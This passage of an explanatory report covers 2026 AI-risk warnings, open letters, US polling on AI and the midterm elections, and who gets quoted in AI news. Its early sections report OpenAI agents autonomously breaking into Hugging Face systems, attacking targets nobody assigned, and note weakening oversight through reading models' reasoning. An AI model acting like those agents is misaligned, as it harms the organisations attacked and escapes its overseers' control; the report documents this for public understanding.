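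Reports differ on the date of the attack. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had disclosed exactly when it took place. Hugging Face later published an analysis that puts the hacking between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, written in September, wrongly dates the attack to "last month", or August, when both companies had already described it in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation on 26 August, which may explain the mistake.

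Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On a podcast, he said the industry might have to pace development so society has time to adapt.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's admission, on 28 July, employees of several competing AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,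 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the employees did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories to the letter on the first day. Nearly a quarter of them, 267, did not give their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total reached 1,224 the next day. By 4 August it had passed 1,300, according to New Jersey congressman Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026), a press release supporting the letter.

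The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but signatories were a small minority of their companies' workforces. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces a tally from the evening of publication that takes staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
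| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Anthropic employed about a fifth of these people, but its employees provided half of the signatures. Almost nobody signed from Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. Senior researchers across the industry therefore agreed, but agreement among the staff below them was uneven.

Some people who fear extinction thought the letter too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He objected that signatories took "emerging risks" to include the end of humanity, while readers would think of today's security breaches. thezvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter text would have had fewer signatures. The 2023 extinction statement's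 organisers had faced the same trade-off, and they kept the word "extinction" but dropped any request for action. The 2026 letter makes a request but does not mention extinction.

### The second week of September

On Sunday 6 September OpenAI published "An Alien Mind", an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, alongside a second post on how far the company had automated its own research. Fortune (2026) covered both. In the second post, OpenAI said that each researcher was running more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

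Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, was much gloomier. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, well enough to keep growing its systems at full speed for much longer. He reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on one of its main safeguards, reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it saw no other way to stay at the front of the field. The one argument he gave for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that the world would need them as a defence against dangerous ones.

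On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

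Coxon began giving interviews the same day. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) lists coverage by CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios. On 9 September the *Guardian* ran an analysis of how seriously to take the warnings. It quoted Russell, the former British defence secretary Des Browne, and sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who saw "Terminator" scenarios as a distraction from real problems. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to listen to Coxon, and Vox headlined an article "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". By the weekend Coxon was telling the BBC presenter Laura Kuenssberg that people in the industry were frightened and that some had looked at buying property in the country.

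Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents at Hugging Face had acted like a fanatically devoted group, attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

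He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

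He wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and that progress would still seem fast. The coverage left out much of this. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the proposal as a call for an immediate slowdown and introduced the danger with the earlier of Amodei's two dates, a takeover of the internet in as little as six months.

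Altman and Musk replied within hours. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, but his only firm promise was to admit evaluators to OpenAI, and they could verify a slowdown but not cause one. Musk, who had also signed the 2023 pause letter (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), wrote "Dario is right" and promised nothing. SmarterArticles reports, without giving a date, that Hassabis called the direction correct. News agencies made the agreement the main story, as in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which The Times of Israel compiled from AFP and Reuters reports. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. By 17 September, Grech wrote, neither Altman nor Musk had spoken up again to defend it.

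### How much attention did the 2026 warnings get?

Nobody seems to have published a count of news items or search figures over time for this wave either. The signature totals measure support inside the companies, and the lists of outlets that bloggers compiled don't show how many people read the coverage. Berkowitz wrote that this was the week when the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness". A reporter's judgment is some evidence, but Axios had already announced a "historic tipping point" in July, after "Pacing the Frontier". The two claims are compatible, because the July article was about momentum for slowing AI down and the September one was about the public. Still, journalists have a reason to present a story they are covering as a turning point.

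SmarterArticles and Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, both suggest that the warnings of 2026 reached people whom earlier ones had not. Television interviewers, a country singer and the president all reacted within a week, which supports this view. But the 2023 warnings also led to questions at the White House and interviews around the world, and without article counts nobody can say which wave of coverage was larger.

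The evidence on how long the second wave lasted is somewhat better. Two members of Congress formally introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. Related events were thus still occurring two months after the peak, as they had in 2023. These events show that politicians and executives remained interested, but the public may not have.

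### What makes a warning newsworthy?

Journalists and commentators have attributed the spread of these warnings to the speakers' standing, their willingness to speak against their own interests, agreement among rivals, and an incident that everyone could point to. Each explanation fits some of the cases, but for each, another warning with the same advantage drew much less notice. Without counts, that comparison is a judgement based on the surviving coverage.

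Hinton's standing clearly helped him, since his departure would hardly have been news if he had been an ordinary engineer. But on 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates issued a statement called "We Must Act Now", and when Axios listed the disclosures that had built momentum for a slowdown about two weeks later, it did not include the statement. The signatories had warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution had, and much faster, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Coxon, by contrast, drew attention without Hinton's standing. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) criticised that attention, pointing out that he was 27 and had spent four months at Anthropic. His employers' names seem to have helped him as Hinton's reputation helped Hinton, because even a reader who had never heard of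 Coxon could see that he had worked at both of the leading companies.

People who warn against their own interests are harder to dismiss. Axios ended its September article by noting that the calls came from those with the strongest incentives to keep the race going. Coxon gave up a job and, anticipating suspicion, wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders spoke, and Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale beyond 2026 because of safety concerns. Critics still suspected Amodei of seeking a commercial advantage. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took limited risk, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording.

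An earlier resignation involved a larger sacrifice but drew less attention. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His resignation got little coverage until the following month, when reporters learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such promises. His reasons were close to Coxon's, but Coxon may have drawn more attention because he spoke in public about everyone dying, or because readers had heard much more about AI by 2026.

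Agreement among rivals is news because it is rare. The Associated Press made this point in the opening line of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That rarity also helps explain why the 2023 statement got so much attention despite its length of only 22 words. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions jointly warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor AI by reading its written reasoning, but the warning mostly interested the technology press. A year later, Pachocki said this safeguard was weakening. Agreement among rivals on a technical point is not a story for general readers unless they are told what will happen to them if the experts are right.

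The Hugging Face incident helps test whether a concrete event is enough to make major news. By 16 July, the public could read that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that nobody knew whose agent it was for another five days. When OpenAI admitted the agent was its own, international news agencies took up the story, and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle drew on three of them for *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The break-in was no more serious on 21 July than on 16 July, but the public now knew that the agent belonged to the maker of ChatGPT, a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

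Even then the incident did not alarm the general public at once. Garfinkle quotes a colleague at *Fortune*, Emily Forlini, who thought it had prepared readers for Coxon by giving them a tangible example of AI going rogue. Forlini also mentioned growing worry, unrelated to the incident, about jobs and data centres' energy use. Garfinkle compares Coxon with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. That was a sizable story too, but Lemoine's only evidence was his own conversations with the chatbot, and readers could not yet try ChatGPT.

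Amodei's own essays support the view that a warning gets more attention when it follows an event. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which had the text before publication, presented it as a warning to the world. In June he wrote another, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Neither set off a reaction like the one to his September essay, when he could point to agents that had already escaped. But the escape may not explain the whole difference, because the September essay was also far shorter than the January one, made a demand that fit in a headline, and came four days after Coxon's resignation.

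Warnings can also become major news without an incident. They did in the spring of 2023, when no AI system had broken into anything of note. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have had the same effect as an incident, because readers could see for themselves that the technology had suddenly improved.

"Pacing the Frontier" fits these explanations least well. Its signatories included some of the most senior people in the field. They worked for rival companies, asked for a means of restraining their own industry, and published a week after OpenAI's confession. The letter made the business and technology news, and at least one congressman endorsed it, but Coxon brought the subject to daytime audiences six weeks later, largely on his own. The wording probably explains part of the difference. "It could kill us all" frightens people without further explanation, unlike a request that Washington help develop governance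 tools. By the end of July, the letter also had competition from similar texts. According to SiliconANGLE, economists had called for stronger AI regulation a few days earlier, technology companies had published a plea for open-source models the Friday before, and Hassabis had proposed a new standards body that same month.

Coxon was also lucky in his timing. On 3 September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which its leaders presented as a leap towards human-level AI. The same day, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the bill to ban superintelligence that they would introduce later that month. By Bennett's reasoning, their announcement should have made it easier for critics outside government to get a hearing. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. AI was therefore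 already at the top of the news when his posts appeared, and there was fresh evidence that the systems he feared were improving quickly. In a quieter week, the same posts might have attracted no more notice than Kokotajlo's resignation did.

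## How worried is the public, and does the issue sway votes?

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, American pollsters had finished several surveys on AI. Most respondents were worried about AI, thought it was developing too fast and had little trust in the people who run AI companies. Yet in polls on the November elections, AI ranked far below the cost of living.

### American opinion in late September 2026

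Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The university interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

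The words "could potentially" make the statement easy to agree with, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably be concerned about it. Far fewer people expect it to happen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June, 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The events of the summer may explain some of the gap between 27 and 73 per cent, but the wording probably explains most of it.

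Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent said humans and 33 per cent said agents. The interviews took place two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the same month that Amodei and others warned about losing control of such systems. Many Americans therefore shared the industry's alarm about AI but were more worried about a different danger. Because respondents had to choose, some of the 52 per cent may also have been very worried about agents.

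Most of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in company leaders: 45 per cent had none, 29 per cent had not so much, 21 per cent had some and only 3 per cent had a lot. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, reports similar distrust in an earlier survey of 2,716 people, conducted in March. In that survey, 67 per cent distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry when they promised that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 56 per cent distrusted them when they promised economic gains for everyone. Blue Rose asked only about reassurances, so its figures do not show whether people also disbelieve executives who issue warnings.

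AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Of these, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About as many wanted the same for protecting workers, but only around half did for promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

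In the same week, Quinnipiac asked people what AI companies should do and offered four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The combined 77 per cent is 13 points higher than the share who thought the pace too fast in AP-NORC's poll. Both results can be right, because a person may find the current pace tolerable and still prefer a slower one when offered it, and because Quinnipiac offered two cautious answers and AP-NORC only one.

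### Did the warnings change people's minds?

The best way to find out would be to ask the same people the same question before and after the second week of September, but none of these polls did that. Quinnipiac University repeated some of its questions with new samples, including in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which it interviewed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March.

| Quinnipiac polls of American adults | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
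|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm or good | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | – |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | – |
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | – | 65% | 72% |

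Between March and September 2026, the share of people who expected more harm than good from AI fell by two points. With samples of this size, chance is a plausible explanation for any change smaller than about five points, so opinion may have moved slightly in either direction or not at all. The share had risen by 11 points over the previous year, before any of the summer's or autumn's warnings. Over that year, the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four, so much of the rise may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

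YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews with Americans from 18 to 21 September, found a larger shift in opinion than Quinnipiac did. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, whereas Quinnipiac's repeated question was about AI's effect on people's daily lives. The two results are consistent if the September warnings, which were about catastrophe, made AI seem more dangerous without changing how people judged its everyday effects.

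Concern was already high before Coxon spoke. On 10 September, two days after he resigned, The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) cited an NBC News poll in which 70 per cent of adults were more worried than excited about AI, and about two thirds thought it posed a high risk to society. Given that timing, NBC had almost certainly finished most of its interviews before the public had heard of Coxon.

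Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was advancing too fast was about the same in Blue Rose's January poll (67 per cent) as in AP-NORC's September poll (65 per cent). Among all respondents, the share appears to rise from 57 to 64 per cent, but 15 per cent of Blue Rose's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an answer. The firms also recruit respondents differently, so even the comparison among people with an opinion is rough.

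Opposition to local data centres rose seven points between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, the clearest increase in its figures. The September warnings are unlikely to explain much of it. The Annenberg surveys, which questioned the same people in the spring and the summer, had already recorded a larger increase. Many opponents also gave reasons that have little to do with rogue agents, with 72 per cent citing electricity costs and 64 per cent citing water use in Quinnipiac's March poll.

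A larger jump in general concern seems to have followed the first wave of warnings, in 2023. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023, then levelled off, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. The timing suggests that the events of early 2023 worried people, but not how much of the worry came from the warnings and how much from ChatGPT itself. Pew's 50 per cent and NBC's 70 per cent do not form a trend, because nearly four in ten of Pew's respondents chose "equally" and so were not counted as concerned.

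At least one measure of public concern fell after ChatGPT appeared. In surveys that Gallup conducted with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024, when more than half said it did equal amounts of both. Together with Quinnipiac's figures, this suggests that alarm eased or stalled after 2023 and grew again between spring 2025 and spring 2026, though no single series covers the whole period.

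Americans are unusually worried by international standards. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The median across the countries was 34 per cent. South Koreans use advanced technology at least as much as Americans do, so exposure to AI alone cannot explain the difference. Baumann and colleagues found that acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland after ChatGPT's launch, but their data end in the summer of 2023 and so cannot show how people responded to the warnings of 2026.

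### How questions change the answers

The answers a poll offers can change its result more than a year of news does. In March, Quinnipiac offered four degrees of concern about AI, and 80 per cent of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. About a week later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings and let them select as many as they liked. Only 47 per cent selected "concerned", while 54 per cent selected "cautious". Evidently, many people who say they are somewhat concerned when a pollster offers that answer would otherwise describe themselves in milder terms.

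Neutral answers have a similar effect, and two polls of registered voters from early 2026 show its size. NBC surveyed 1,000 voters between 27 February and 3 March (The Washington Times, 2026), and Fox News surveyed 1,001 between 17 and 20 April (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

| Subject | Result with few neutral answers | Result with many neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
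| Effect on daily life | Quinnipiac, March: more harm 55%, more good 34% | Fox News, April: hurts 38%, helps 33%, no difference 28% |
| Opinion of AI | Fox News, April: favourable 43%, unfavourable 54% | NBC News, February–March: favourable 26%, unfavourable 46% |
| Party better at handling AI | Fox News, April: Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% | NBC News, February–March: Democrats 19%, Republicans 20%, neither good 33%, little difference 24% |

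When a poll about AI's effect on daily life offers "no difference" as an answer, the people who choose it seem to be mainly those who would otherwise say AI does harm. The share who see a benefit is almost the same in the Fox poll, which offered that answer, as in the Quinnipiac poll, which did not, but the share who see harm is 17 points lower in the Fox poll. Quinnipiac interviewed all adults and Fox only registered voters, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. A majority that expects more harm than good may therefore include many people who have noticed little effect on their lives and lean towards pessimism when they have to choose.

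Answers also depend on what the question asks about. In the Blue Rose deck, 18 per cent of people were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society as a whole and 39 per cent were pessimistic. On the "future development" of AI, which might mean little more than whether the technology will improve, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. A campaigner and a company could each cite a result from the same firm that suits their case.

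Merely naming AI as a cause can raise worry about job loss. Blue Rose found that 56 per cent were concerned about themselves or a family member losing a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 per cent were concerned about such a loss for any reason. The risk of losing a job for any reason includes the risk of losing it to AI, so it must be at least as large. Mentioning AI probably gives respondents a vivid picture of how the loss might happen.

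Pollsters also have clients and causes, which can affect the questions they ask. Blue Rose asked people whether the government should prioritise helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits technology companies' profits, or giving those companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". People preferred the first by 58 to 20 per cent. Few people would choose the second as worded, and a company's pollster could write a more popular version, for example by describing the jobs that new industries create. Blue Rose's deck ends by recommending populist messages about AI that increase support for Democrats, so the firm had a reason to find the public receptive to them.

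Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues among voters' concerns. That finding is more credible because the firm urges politicians to campaign on AI and so has an interest in reporting that voters rank it near the top.

### Who worries most?

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans in every poll that allows a comparison. In March, 49 per cent of Democrats told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, against 28 per cent of Republicans. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that the risks were very serious. AP-NORC (2026) found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI development was too fast. The margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so chance cannot explain the 22-point gap.

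Democrats and Republicans differ mostly in how worried they are. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. According to Labow, similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high importance to human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, but this cannot have created the party gap, which was already almost as wide in March as in YouGov's September poll.

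Opinion varies less consistently with age. In Quinnipiac's March poll, similar shares of Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, and baby boomers were very concerned (35 and 39 per cent), but 81 per cent of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66 per cent of baby boomers and 57 per cent of the oldest group, born before 1946. The age divide was wider in NBC's poll. Unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by more than 40 points among both men and women aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favourable on balance.

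Annenberg found that young adults use AI more than older adults but are more pessimistic about what it will do to the country. Other polls agree, except that Blue Rose found the opposite pattern when it asked about AI's future development. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 11 points among adults under 35, while pessimists led by four points among those over 64. The question may explain this difference, since a young person can expect impressive progress in AI and also expect to suffer from it.

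In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned about it, at 50 per cent, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also the most likely to be very excited, at 12 per cent compared with 3 per cent. Ignorance of the technology therefore doesn't explain public worry well, at least if people judge their own knowledge accurately. Among women, 44 per cent were very concerned, compared with 32 per cent of men.

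### Concern without priority

Concern about AI can have little effect on voters' priorities. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly two thirds of those who listed AI therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other harms in mind. Rounding makes these small figures imprecise, but they give little sign that expecting extinction makes a voter much more likely to list AI.

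Polls in 2026 differed widely on how important AI was to voters, largely because their questions differed. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts for a single issue that Congress should make a top priority, while other polls let voters name or rate several.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Task for voters | Result for AI or data centres |
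|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | 5–14 May | Choose one top priority for Congress | AI 1% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | List two top issues | AI 6% |
| AP-NORC | 8–12 October | Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | AI 35% |
| Gallup | 1–19 October | Rate the importance of each issue to their vote | Data-centre construction "extremely important" to 30% |

The rise from 1 to 35 per cent comes mostly from relaxing the limit on how many issues a voter could name. AI's position within each poll is a better guide. In AP-NORC's October poll of 1,119 adults, reported by EconoTimes, 85 per cent named the economy, 84 per cent the cost of living, 69 per cent health care and 64 per cent the war with Iran. AI was 50 points behind the economy, even though respondents could name both. Gallup's respondents likewise put data centres well behind Iran, which 47 per cent rated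 as extremely important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading issues in that survey.

Blue Rose's deck reports that AI rose in importance more than any other issue over the year to early 2026. This fits the growth in concern that Quinnipiac recorded over much the same period, but AI was close to the bottom of Blue Rose's list of 39 issues, so it had more room to rise than those near the top. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that 6 per cent thought AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in November, while 93 per cent picked inflation and the cost of living.

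Jain and The Argument's Kobe Yank-Jacobs think AI's dangers remain theoretical to voters who do not see them in their own lives. Other polls support them. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Fox found that 56 per cent of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, while 30 per cent thought it hurt their own lives. People who expect AI to harm mainly others have a reason to tell pollsters they are worried but vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

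If the theory is right, priority should rise when the harm arrives. Jain compares AI to abortion. Ending the national right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. In The Argument's poll, most voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain considers the two most exposed to AI. This may support the theory, although few voters work in software and many may only have read about layoffs there. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient. The comparison with abortion may also overstate AI's potential as an election issue, because voters in 2022 knew which party had wanted the change.

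Voters saw no clear division between the parties on AI. In July, 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI, according to Pew Research Center (2026). *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) gives the sample size as 3,554. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Democrats gained little from this. Fox's April poll showed a five-point Democratic lead, but that was within the margin of error, and the reported answers did not include "neither". Voters who fear AI but see no difference between the candidates on it have to choose for some other reason.

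### The November 2026 elections

Polls taken at the 2026 midterms covered data centres more than AI as a whole. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in its exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes how several Democrats who won governorships from Republicans had campaigned against data centres.

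Voters can see where a data centre will go and what it may do to their electricity bills, and a candidate can promise to block it. AI risk in general lacks both features. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, an associate professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance once it "acquires a physical address". But opposing a data centre is a weak sign of concern about wider AI risk. Someone who happily uses a chatbot may oppose a data centre because of its noise, and someone who fears extinction from AI may still welcome the construction jobs.

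CBS News concluded that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But opponents made up so much of the electorate that their vote could not differ greatly from the overall result. Democrats were also ahead for other reasons. A month earlier, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that Democrats led by eight points among registered voters and that Trump's approval had dropped to 30 per cent. To show that data centres changed votes, a study would need to compare similar places with and without a proposed site, or ask the same voters about their intentions before and after the issue arose locally.

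A separate election survey suggests that few people voted mainly because of AI. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that about four in ten voters thought the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

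Data centres may have affected some close races, even if they were no voter's top issue. The best evidence against a large effect is that Republican voters overwhelmingly chose Republican candidates, even though CBS News found that most of them opposed having a new data centre in their area.

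## Who gets quoted in news about AI?

Voters' knowledge of AI's wider risks depends partly on whom reporters quote. In studies of journalism, a source is a person or organization that a news item quotes or paraphrases. Sources supply opinions as well as facts. If a reporter asks about chatbots in schools, the head of a software company will probably describe what the product can do, while a teacher will describe what pupils do with it. Bennett expected journalists to take their range of views mainly from officials. In AI news, people from companies far outnumber officials, but researchers disagree about whether they also outnumber academics.

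### British coverage before ChatGPT

In 2018 *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources, more than any other group, compared with about 17 per cent for academics. Two thirds of the sources came from outside industry, so the claim that the debate is industry-led rests at least as much on what prompted the articles. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about a company's products, initiatives or announcements, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

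The line between industry and academia is also blurred, because many academics work with companies. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used Google Scholar citation counts to list the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched for each name in 34 British and 80 American news outlets, going back to 1980.

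The ten most mentioned academics received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, while more than half of the academics on each list received none. Only 6 per cent of the 300 academics were women, and they received 6.7 per cent of the mentions.

Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between academics' citations, a measure of their standing among other researchers, and their mentions in the news. The best predictor of news mentions was a tie to industry. The 49 academics with such ties made up 16 per cent of those listed and had 18.3 per cent of the citations, but received 64.8 per cent of the news mentions.

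One likely reason reporters quote people with industry ties is that technology companies have large press offices. A British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Reporters on tight deadlines also return to people who speak well, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so one appearance leads to more. But companies also hire academics who are already prominent, so some academics may have been quoted often before they had industry ties.

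These figures cover only highly cited specialists, and a mention is not always a quotation. They still suggest that some of the 17 per cent whom the 2018 study counted as academics also had ties to companies.

### One American newspaper and ten German ones

The highest figure for the technology industry comes from a study of the *New York Times*. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned. People in civil society organisations made up 3.5 per cent of those mentioned.

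Technology workers thus had a larger share of the quotations than of the mentions, which supports Barakat's view that the newspaper used them as authorities and not only as subjects. The newspaper's wording also supports this view. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert".

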